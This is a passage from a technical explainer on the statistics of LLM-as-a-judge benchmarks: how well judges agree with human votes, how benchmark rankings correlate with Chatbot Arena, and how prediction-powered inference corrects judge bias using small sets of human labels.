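LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent judge but less accurate. It repeated the same mistakes, so another 100 runs would not have revealed them. Disagreement among the nine human graders can't explain the low correlations, because their grades had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. This is unusually high for independent graders, possibly because many of the responses were clearly bad.

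The two judges' grades correlated more with each other (0.53) than with people's grades, as one would expect if the judges shared some errors. LLaMA-3-8B's correlation with people was 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics.

Both judges in the study are old and small, and all the responses came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is far weaker than any model on a current leaderboard. The study's correlations are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a large judge would be in late 2026.

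### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

An agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents a group of annotators as well as a member of the group does.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks who matches the remaining annotators better, that person or the judge. Suppose Anna and Ben prefer email A to the landlord, Carla prefers email B, and the judge picks A:

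| Person left out | Person's matches with the other two | Judge's matches with the same two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | level |
| Ben | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | level |
| Carla | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | judge ahead |

The makers repeat this for every comparison. For each annotator, they calculate how often the judge did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, they add 10 percentage points to the judge's rate against crowd workers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against experts. The judge wins against an annotator if its adjusted rate is significantly higher than the person's. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

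The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 comparisons. Calderon and colleagues tried it on 120 MT-Bench comparisons with votes from three experts, who agreed with each other 66% of the time. None of the six models passed, and none won against even one of the experts. The models included GPT-4o, which is newer than the GPT-4 that Zheng and colleagues had found comparable to people. Both results can hold because similar average agreement is a weaker requirement than a statistically significant result against individual annotators. A judge that fails the test may still be as good as a person, but the data don't justify using it in place of one.

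Calderon and colleagues also compare judges by their average advantage probability, which is how often the judge does at least as well as the person left out. GPT-4o had the highest value on MT-Bench, 0.77, but still failed the test.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, February 2026) used GPT-5 mini to judge which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. The paper checked these verdicts against votes from 288 people, who each judged 10 of 50 pairs. The advantage probability was 0.841, and GPT-5 mini agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs. Two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time, and alpha was 0.118.

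The 0.841 includes every case in which the judge and the person agreed, so even a bad judge would score well above zero. If people split in the same proportion on every pair of arguments, 56% agreement between them would mean a split of about 67 to 33. A judge that tossed a coin would have an advantage probability of about 0.66, and another randomly chosen person would have about 0.78. GPT-5 mini's 0.841 is higher than both. But under the same assumption, it would agree with a single voter only about 58% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.15, close to the values that Lushtaku and colleagues found on Arena. A judge with a kappa this low can therefore still predict the majority better than an individual voter does.

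The original test requires the same annotators to label many of the same items. Voters on a public site usually label only a few each, so Omar and colleagues developed a version that needs three votes per comparison but doesn't require them to come from the same people. It works like this:

1. Draw a random sample of comparisons, with three human votes for each, and compute alpha.
2. Replace one of the three votes on each comparison with the judge's verdict and compute alpha again.
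3. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the samples.

The margin is 10% of the human disagreement. If people have an alpha of 0.30, their disagreement is 0.70, so replacing a vote may lower alpha by up to 0.07. In simulations with 100 comparisons, the test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than people and less than 5% of those that were less accurate. On a set of images with known correct labels, it accepted eight of the nine judge setups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

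Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 35% of cases when the prompt asked them to reason step by step, and in 47% with the best prompt for each case. The result depended heavily on the dataset. Every judge passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets.

The test is meaningful only if people agree to some extent. When human alpha fell below 0.1 in the simulations, even a judge that answered at random could pass, because the margin grows with human disagreement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before running the test. The votes on plastics arguments would not qualify, and neither would most of the preference datasets they examined. Arena's public data has only one vote per comparison, so it can't be used for either test. A benchmark maker would have to show some of those pairs to new voters.

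## Checking the whole ranking against the human ranking

Benchmark makers usually sum up their evidence in one number, the correlation between the benchmark's results and Arena's. In 2024 WildBench and Arena-Hard both reported about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Studies of newer models have found much lower figures. The numbers are hard to compare because there are several kinds of correlation, and all of them depend on which models the study includes.

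### Three correlations for five models

Suppose five invented models have these results:

| Model | Arena score | Rank on Arena | Benchmark win rate | Rank on benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1,500 | 1 | 55% | 3 |
| T | 1,490 | 2 | 62% | 1 |
| V | 1,480 | 3 | 58% | 2 |
| W | 1,400 | 4 | 40% | 4 |
| X | 1,300 | 5 | 20% | 5 |

Kendall's tau compares the models pair by pair. Five models form ten pairs. The benchmark puts T and V above U, while Arena has U above both, so those two pairs are in the wrong order and the other eight are right:

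$$\tau = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.6$$

Without ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ) / 2, which is 20% here.

Spearman correlation uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. U is off by two places and T and V by one each, so the squared differences add up to 6. With *n* models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7$$

Squaring makes one large displacement count for more than several small ones.

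Pearson correlation ignores ranks and measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. If *x* is a model's Arena score, *y* its win rate, and a bar marks the average,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y - \bar{y})^2}} = 0.98$$

The Pearson correlation is as high as 0.98 largely because W and X score far below the other models on both scales. Without them, it falls to −0.43 and tau falls to −0.33. The benchmark also ranked the users' favourite model third, which a reader could not tell from the 0.98 alone.

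### Measures that take uncertainty into account

These correlations don't account for uncertainty in the scores. Swapping two models that are practically tied counts as a mistake, and an order that is correct by luck gets full credit. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* therefore adds three other measures.

The first is separability. If every win rate in the example has a margin of 4 points either way, the confidence intervals of T, U and V overlap. The benchmark still separates the other seven of the ten pairs, so its separability is 70%.

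Agreement with confidence also uses Arena's intervals. A pair scores 1 if both rankings separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking doesn't separate them. The result is the average score over all pairs. If Arena's margins are 6 points, it separates eight pairs, including U and V. Seven pairs score 1 and three score 0, so the agreement is 0.7. The two pairs that the benchmark puts in the wrong order score 0 rather than −1, because the benchmark doesn't separate the models in either pair.

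The pair-rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecaster. Bootstrapping gives a probability *P* that one model is worse than another, and the outcome *O* is 1 if it is worse on Arena and 0 if it is not. Over *N* pairs,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum (P - O)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. A forecast made with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. A forecast made with 60% confidence adds 0.16 if it is correct and 0.36 if it is wrong.

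The paper applied these measures to 20 models, using Arena's ranking for all English prompts in April 2024. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and the number of pairs in the wrong order can be calculated from tau.

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall's tau | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 19 | 21 | 34 |
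| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

MT-Bench has almost as high a Spearman correlation as Arena-Hard, but it can separate only 43 of the 190 pairs, so its agreement with confidence is just 26.6%. (The paper's text gives 22.6%, which is the separability.) MT-Bench still has a better Brier score than AlpacaEval, presumably because its wrong predictions had lower confidence.

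The agreement figures don't quite fit the paper's definition. A pair that the benchmark can't separate scores 0, so agreement should never be higher than separability, yet Arena-Hard has 90.9% agreement and 87.4% separability. The agreement figures may include only the pairs that Arena separates. In the five-model example, this would raise agreement from 7 out of 10 to 7 out of 8.

High separability also doesn't mean the order is right, since a judge with a consistent bias can separate models very well. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Arena-Hard still separated 83.7% of the pairs, but Spearman correlation fell to 77.0% and the Brier score rose to 0.170.

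### WildBench's 0.98

Lin and colleagues reported a Pearson correlation of 0.98 between WildBench's pairwise scores and Arena's scores for hard English prompts, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.89 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. These figures cover only the six models with the highest Arena scores, out of fourteen that had results on all the benchmarks. The researchers emphasized these six because future models will mostly compete with the top models.

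There is good reason to look at the top models, but six are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.86 to nearly 1 for WildBench and 0.37 to 0.99 for Arena-Hard. The six also weren't especially close. They spanned 107 Arena points, from GPT-4 Turbo at 1,251 to the small Llama 3 8B at 1,144. Qwen1.5 72B was next, one point lower at 1,143. If it had replaced Llama 3 8B, WildBench's correlation without the length rule would have been 0.90 instead of 0.98.

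Over all 14 models, WildBench had a tau of 0.912 and Arena-Hard 0.890. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so WildBench put four pairs in the wrong order and Arena-Hard five. A difference of one pair is very weak evidence that WildBench was the better predictor, though it may well have been.

The correlation is not a fully independent test either, because the researchers chose WildBench's 500-character limit for its high correlation with Arena. The choice made almost no difference here, since the correlation for the top six models was 0.984 with or without the limit. But a team that tries many prompts, anchors and corrections on the same 14 models could raise its correlation considerably by chance. It would be safer to choose the settings using some of the models and report the correlation on the others.

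### Arena-Hard's 98.6%

The summary of the Arena-Hard paper reports a 98.6% correlation with human rankings. The same 20 models have four sets of results, depending on the human ranking and on whether the researchers applied style control, the correction for length and formatting:

| Arena ranking | Arena-Hard scores | Spearman | Pairs in the wrong order | Agreement with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
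| all English prompts | ordinary | 93.2% | 19 | 90.9% |
| hard English prompts | ordinary | 96.7% | 12 | 98.6% |
| hard English prompts, style-controlled | ordinary | 94.9% | 14 | 94.4% |
| hard English prompts, style-controlled | style-controlled | 98.6% | 6 | 98.6% |

The 98.6% correlation applies only to the last row. The comparison is reasonable because Arena-Hard consists of hard English prompts and both rankings are corrected for style. It shows that GPT-4 Turbo and Arena's voters ranked these models almost identically on such prompts once the effects of style were removed. The first row is more relevant for predicting ordinary votes on all English prompts, and there the benchmark got three times as many pairs wrong. None of the rows covers other languages.

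### Lower agreement on newer models

Later studies have checked Arena-Hard or similar benchmarks against newer Arena rankings.

| Study | Instructions | Judge | Models | Agreement with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) | Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4 Turbo | 20, from GPT-4 Turbo to Vicuna 33B | Spearman 0.93, tau 0.80 |
| Liu and colleagues (November 2025) | Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4 Turbo | 23, from 10th to 119th place on Arena | Spearman 0.91 |
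| Don-Yehiya and colleagues (March 2026) | Arena-Hard v2.0 | DeepSeek-V3 | 22 newer models | average tau 0.48 |
| Lushtaku and colleagues (August 2026) | English prompts from the Arena 140K set | seven judges | 20 strong models | Spearman 0.67 to 0.78 |

The second row comes from Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*. They used Arena's style-controlled ranking from April 2025. But applying style control to Arena-Hard as well lowered its correlation from 0.905 to 0.882, the opposite of the 2024 result. AlpacaEval's correlation was much lower, at 0.761 for the raw win rate and 0.746 with length control. They note that every benchmark they tested correlated less with Arena than its makers had reported.

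Don-Yehiya and colleagues computed a ranking with each of their 22 models as the anchor. Tau between these rankings and Arena's ranged from 0.32 with o3 as the anchor to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. At the average tau of 0.48, about 60 of the 231 model pairs (26%) were in the opposite order from Arena's ranking, compared with 10% for Arena-Hard in 2024.

Tau is usually lower than Spearman correlation for the same data, so the last two rows of the table are closer than they look. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a tau of 0.48 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67.

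The results from Lushtaku and colleagues are very uncertain because they cover only 20 models. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest correlation with the human ranking, 0.78 (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.92), and Qwen3.5 27B had the lowest, 0.67 (0.28 to 0.87). These intervals overlap so much that the correlations are little help in choosing a judge. Qwen3.5 9B had a higher correlation than the 122-billion-parameter version (0.75 and 0.69), although it agreed with people less often on single comparisons.

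### Why the figures differ

The studies used different models, judges, prompts and human rankings, so the table alone can't show how much each of these matters. Some studies contain enough data to look at one factor at a time.

The range of models compared has a very large effect on the correlation with the human ranking. Liu and colleagues list every model's Arena rank and Arena-Hard score. The Spearman correlation between the two is 0.905 for all 23 models, but only 0.34 for the ten that ranked highest on Arena. The judge, the prompts and the human ranking are the same in both calculations. Among these ten models, Arena-Hard placed Gemini 1.5 Flash third and Qwen2.5 72B fourth, while Arena placed them ninth and tenth. Most of the high overall correlation comes from distinguishing strong models like Gemini 2.0 Flash from weaker ones like Llama 3 8B.

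Over such a wide range of models, even a test that doesn't measure which responses people prefer can match Arena well. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response follows precise instructions, many of them about format. Its correlation with Arena for the same 23 models was 0.919, slightly higher than Arena-Hard's. Liu and colleagues also built AlignEval, which has models judge existing pairs of responses and ranks the models by how often they choose the same response as a strong model. The version based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts reached 0.885 without evaluating the models' own writing. Better models tend to be better at many things, so a correlation of about 0.9 on a wide range of models is weak evidence that a benchmark measures human preference specifically. Benchmark makers should report what a simple test like IFEval achieves on the same models.

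The judge matters too, as the earlier comparison of judges on Arena-Hard showed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found large differences when their judges compared all pairs of models without an anchor:

| Judge | Tau with Arena's ranking |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 |

DeepSeek-V3's full comparison did only slightly better than the average anchor, so using a single anchor was not the main reason for the low agreement.

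The effects of the benchmark version and the choice of human ranking are harder to assess. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared Arena-Hard v2.0 with Arena's main text ranking, which covers everything users ask. The 2024 results suggest that a ranking for hard prompts would have matched the benchmark better, but not by enough to raise tau from 0.5 to 0.8. The other published figures don't isolate the effect of moving from v0.1 to v2.0.

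### When Arena's own order is uncertain

Near the top of the leaderboard, Arena often can't determine the order either. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the top ten text models in the first week of September 2026 with between 1,492 and 1,507 points. A 15-point lead means winning 52% of comparisons. The margins of error ranged from 3 points for a model with 76,015 votes to 11 points for one with 2,906. Going by these rounded figures, only 8 of the 45 pairs of models had intervals that did not overlap, so Arena's separability was about 18% for these ten models, compared with 85.8% for the 20 models in the Arena-Hard paper.

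No one can show that a benchmark reproduces an order Arena hasn't established. If a benchmark ranked these ten models exactly as Arena does, much of the match would be luck. A low correlation wouldn't prove that the judge was wrong, either. Agreement with confidence suits this case better than a plain correlation, as long as the benchmark's makers also state how many pairs Arena could separate. IT之家 reported that the top 30 models were within 45 points of each other in late November, so the problem extends beyond the first few places.

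### How accurate estimated Arena scores are

Some benchmark makers go further and estimate a model's Arena score instead of its rank. In the test by Lushtaku and colleagues described earlier, these estimates were off by 54 points on average. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and independent from model to model. An average error of 54 then means a standard deviation of about 68 points for one model and 96 for the difference between two. The chance of putting two models in the right order depends on how far apart they really are:

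| True gap on Arena | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 56% |
| 45 points | 68% |
| 100 points | 85% |
| 200 points | 98% |

For first and tenth place in September 2026, the estimate would have been little better than a coin toss. These chances may be somewhat too low. If a judge shrinks all the gaps between models by the same proportion, the scores become less accurate but the order stays the same. Some of the error also comes from the small sample. With 2,000 comparisons among 20 models, each model appears about 200 times, which alone gives its score a standard error of roughly 25 points.

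An error of this size matters less when the models' scores are far apart. Lushtaku and colleagues also estimated scores for eight small open models, using 1,000 comparisons for each. The scores ranged from 357 for EuroLLM-1.7B to 1,103 for Qwen3.5 9B, a gap wide enough to rank those two even with imprecise estimates. But Tiny Aya Global and Apertus 8B, with 600 and 586 points, should count as tied.

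### How a weak judge can produce a good ranking

Judges with a kappa of 0.17 match only about 58% of individual Arena votes, yet their rankings resemble Arena's. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order.

Suppose people prefer Model T to Model W 60% of the time, and a judge matches the human preference on 58% of comparisons, with its mistakes spread at random. The judge picks T when it is right about a comparison that T won, or wrong about one that T lost:

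$$0.58 \times 0.60 + 0.42 \times 0.40 = 0.516$$

A 10-point lead over an even split has shrunk to 1.6 points. In general, if the judge is right with probability *a* and people prefer T with probability *p*, the judge's win rate for T is

$$0.5 + (2a - 1)(p - 0.5)$$

As long as *a* is above one half, the better model stays ahead, but detecting its lead takes more comparisons. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.5 / √*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. A lead of 0.016 equals two standard errors when *n* is (1 / 0.016)², or about 3,900.

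| Judge matches people | A 60% human win rate appears as | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| always | 60% | 100 |
| 90% of the time | 58% | 156 |
| 75% of the time | 55% | 400 |
| 58% of the time | 51.6% | 3,906 |

Even with these numbers, the lead would reach two standard errors only about half the time. The 58% judge would need about 6,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the lead with the one-sided sign test described earlier.

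With 750 instructions, the size of Arena-Hard v2.0, the same judge could detect a difference between two models by the two-standard-error rule only if the human win rate were about 73% or more, a gap of about 170 Arena points. It can rank models that are hundreds of points apart quite well, but it has almost no chance of ordering today's top ten correctly.

This calculation assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement is a mistake by the judge. A judge may also match only 58% of votes because users disagree with each other. For example, users might split 58 to 42 on every comparison while the judge always picks the more popular response. If T has the more popular response on 75% of instructions, it wins 54% of the human votes (0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.42) but 75% of the judge's verdicts. Showing that T is better would then take far fewer comparisons with the judge than with human voters.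 This judge and the worst-case judge match the same share of votes, so the number of comparisons a benchmark needs can't be determined from that share alone.

### Errors that don't average out

More comparisons help only if the mistakes are random. Suppose the 58% judge gives W two undeserved wins in every hundred comparisons, perhaps because of W's formatting. T's win rate falls from 51.6% to 49.6%, and W comes out ahead no matter how many instructions the benchmark has. A judge that matches people 90% of the time would put T's win rate at 58% without this bias and 56% with it, so T would stay ahead. A weak judge is more vulnerable to bias because it shrinks the real differences between models but not necessarily the differences created by bias.

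Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs of such persistent errors. They varied the number of instructions from 50 to 750 and compared DeepSeek-V3's ranking with Arena's at each size. With more instructions, the ranking from comparing all pairs became more stable but, on average, no closer to the human ranking. Rankings based on an anchor did get closer, and at about 600 instructions their average agreement with it was roughly the same as the full comparison's. If random mistakes had been the main problem for the full comparison, its agreement with the human ranking should have kept rising. The remaining gap probably reflects lasting differences between the judge's preferences on these prompts and voters' preferences on their own.

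A single correlation hides this kind of error, so benchmark makers should also publish each model's rank on both lists. In the data from Liu and colleagues, five of the six Llama models ranked lower on Arena-Hard than on Arena, by up to five places. Three of the four Qwen models ranked higher, one of them by six places, and the fourth had the same rank on both. Arena-Hard's many coding prompts may favour the Qwen models, or GPT-4 Turbo may rate their responses more highly than voters do. Either way, a new Qwen model would probably rank higher on Arena-Hard than on Arena, despite the overall correlation of 0.905.

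## Correcting benchmark scores with a small set of human labels

Benchmark makers can measure a judge's consistent bias by having people label some of the comparisons it has already decided. They can then use the judge's errors on this calibration set to adjust the overall win rate. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge can't remove the bias.

### Why good agreement doesn't make the win rate right

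Suppose users prefer Model T to the anchor on 500 of 1,000 instructions and prefer the anchor on the other 500. The judge picks T on 90% of the instructions where users prefer T (its sensitivity, *q*₁) and picks the anchor on 70% of those where users prefer the anchor (its specificity, *q*₀). This judge agrees with users 80% of the time, but it picks T 450 times correctly and 150 times by mistake, so it reports a win rate of 60% instead of 50%.

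Another judge might be right 80% of the time on both kinds of instruction. It would have the same agreement rate, but its mistakes would cancel out, giving the correct win rate of 50%. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show how biased a win rate is, or in which direction.

The bias also changes with the model's true win rate. The first judge overrates models that users prefer less than 75% of the time and underrates those above 75%.

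### The sensitivity and specificity correction

Let θ be the share of comparisons in which users prefer T, and *p* the share in which the judge picks T. The judge picks T either correctly or by mistake, so

$$p = \underbrace{q_1\theta}_{\text{picked correctly}} + \underbrace{(1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)}_{\text{picked by mistake}}$$

Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

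For the observed 60%, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's votes.

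Benchmark makers have to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from the calibration set, and dividing by J magnifies any error in the estimates. If they estimate the specificity as 0.65 when it is really 0.70, the corrected win rate falls from 50% to 45%. An error of that size is quite likely with only 50 labelled comparisons in which people prefer the anchor.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is simpler. It subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from its win rate on the remaining comparisons:

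$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j)$$

Here *m* is the number of labelled comparisons, ŷ is 1 if the judge picks T, and *y* is 1 if the person picks T.

Suppose the judge compares T with the anchor on 1,000 instructions, and people label a random 100 of these comparisons:

| | Judge picks T | Judge picks the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| People pick T | 45 | 5 |
| People pick the anchor | 15 | 35 |

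The judge picks T 60 times and people pick T 50 times, so the judge's average error is 10 points in T's favour. On the other 900 instructions, the judge picks T 558 times, or 62%. PPI subtracts the 10 points and estimates T's win rate at 52%.

The confidence interval has to account for both samples. The judge's error is +1 on 15 labelled comparisons, −1 on five and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The standard error of the estimate is therefore

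$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{900} + \frac{0.19}{100}} = 0.046$$

and the 95% interval is 52% plus or minus 9 points. The labelled comparisons account for almost 90% of the variance, so more verdicts from the judge would barely narrow it.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human votes and lets the judge adjust them:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

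People picked T on 50% of the labelled comparisons. The judge picked T more often on the unlabelled comparisons (62%) than on the labelled ones (60%), which suggests that the labelled sample happened to be slightly unfavourable to T. The weight λ sets how much of this 2-point difference to add to the 50%. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The software chooses the weight that makes the interval narrowest. Here that weight is 0.56.

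| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, all 1,000 comparisons | 62% | 59% to 65% |
| 100 human votes alone | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 53% | 40% to 67% |
| PPI | 52% | 43% to 61% |
| PPI++ | 51% | 43% to 59% |

The judge's own interval is by far the narrowest, but it doesn't account for the judge's bias, and all the other estimates fall outside it. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate here than just counting the 100 human votes.

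### Tests on Arena votes

Lee and colleagues tested their correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models from 2023. GPT-4 was the strongest, with an 85% win rate, and LLaMA-13B the weakest, with 21%. GPT-4.1 mini judged the same pairs of responses. In each of 100 runs, the researchers used a random 10% of the comparisons as the calibration set and estimated the win rates from the other 90%.

The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of runs, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, which is too wide to separate models a few points apart.

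The correction didn't always improve the ranking. The table shows how often each method put all six models in the right order, with Kendall's tau in brackets.

| Judge | Share labelled | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% (0.867) | 37% (0.891) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% (0.876) | 40% (0.900) |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% (0.981) | 46% (0.915) |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% (0.948) | 75% (0.967) |

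Six models form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.867 means that Gemini 3 Flash ranked one pair in the wrong order each time. The correction often fixed this error. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already nearly right, and a correction estimated from few labels mostly added noise.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether counting only the human votes would be better. If the true win rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of comparison, their correction is more precise than this count only if the judge is right more than 85% of the time. None of seven judges was accurate enough on Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for estimating GPT-4's win rate.

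### Which method gives narrower intervals

Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026) that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. The proof assumes that the labelled comparisons are a random sample of all comparisons. The difference is greatest for weak judges. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, the sensitivity and specificity correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

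The researchers then used votes from the Arena 140K set that compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, of which 10% formed the calibration set, and the judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. The 90% intervals had these average widths:

- PPI++: 27 to 30 points
- PPI: 35 to 44 points
- sensitivity and specificity correction: 76 to 96 points

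An interval 76 points wide barely narrows down a win rate. The intervals from the raw verdicts were worse in another way, because in some cases they never contained the true value. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals of only 23 to 26 points by the standard formula. With judges this weak and so few labels, even PPI++ apparently did no better than using only the human votes.

The sensitivity and specificity correction has an advantage over PPI when the calibration set has a different win rate from the test set. Suppose T's true win rate is 50%, but the labels come from comparisons in which people preferred the tested model 75% of the time. At 75%, the mistakes made by the judge in the first example cancel, so its average error is zero. PPI would subtract nothing and leave T at 60%. The other correction would still give 50% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the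 same in both sets. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations.

### How a correction reversed a conclusion

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package that applies PPI++ to averages, comparisons and common significance tests.

In one example, a student builds a chatbot that gives feedback on practice job interviews and wants to know whether telling it to write plainly improves the feedback. A judge scores both versions out of 25 on 60 interviews. The plain version scores 0.08 points lower, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the change seems to have had no effect. The student then grades 15 responses from each version and uses those grades to correct the judge's scores. After the correction, the plain version is 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

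The data are simulated, so the true effect is known. Plain writing improved the feedback by 1.5 points but also shortened it, and the judge's preference for long responses hid the improvement. The judge's grades agreed closely with the student's (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect), so checking agreement would not have revealed the bias. The correction worked without the student needing to know about the length bias, but it reversed the conclusion in only about 63% of 60 repetitions, so 15 labels per version are not many even for an effect this large.

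In Arawjo's example with real data, a panel of six judges graded 860 student essays on four topics. The panel had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters. Its grades differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the human grades for the same essays did not (*p* = 0.47). With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test also found no significant difference (*p* = 0.31). Arawjo therefore advises researchers to correct a judge's scores even when its agreement with human raters looks good.

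### Choosing which comparisons to label

People should label a random sample of the benchmark's comparisons. If they label only comparisons on which the judge was confident, its errors will probably look rarer than they are. To compare several models, they should label comparisons on the same instructions for each one.

Developers also have to write and adjust the judge's prompt using data other than the human labels. If they keep changing the prompt until the judge matches the labels, its measured error will be too small. The corrections treat human votes as the truth, so careless or unsuitable voters will bias the result.

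Old Arena votes are free labels, but they come from other instructions, and voting sites often don't choose pairs of models purely at random. They may show new models or close competitors more often. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that frequently shown pairs then have too much influence on the ranking. If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the votes perfectly, this can produce a wrong order even with unlimited votes.

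Their version of PPI weights each vote by 1 divided by the probability of the site showing that pair. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance of being shown counts five times as much as one on a pair with a 10% chance, so anyone reusing the votes needs these probabilities. They also prove that the site has to keep choosing some pairs at random unless the judge is perfect.

### How many labels to buy

The value of the judge's verdicts depends on ρ, their correlation with human votes. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human votes that would be as informative as *m* labels combined with the judge's verdicts on all *N* comparisons:

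$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - m/N)}$$

In the example with 1,000 comparisons, ρ² is 0.375, so the 100 labels are worth about 151. The best judges that Lushtaku and colleagues tested on recent Arena votes had a kappa of 0.17. If both responses win about equally often, that kappa corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.03, so 100 labels are worth only 103.

The next table shows roughly how many human labels it takes to estimate a 50% win rate to within 5 points, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge.

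| Method | Judge with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7 | Judge with a kappa of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes alone | 384 | 384 |
| PPI++ | 240 | 373 |
| PPI | 292 | 638 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 640 | 12,900 |

PPI++ saves 144 labels per model with the better judge and 11 with the weaker one. With the weaker judge, the other two methods are worse than using no judge.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or version, with 15 as the absolute minimum, and a ρ² of at least 0.4. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. These minimums are enough to run the correction but not to distinguish models or versions with close scores. A benchmark maker could start with about 50 random labels, estimate ρ², and use the formula to decide whether to collect more or drop the judge.

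Extra LLM verdicts soon stop improving precision. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human-labelled product searches with Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 others. This reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about as much as 18 more human labels would have, and the verdicts cost $946. Verdicts on only 3,000 searches gave nearly the same precision.

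### When a new model makes the judge err differently

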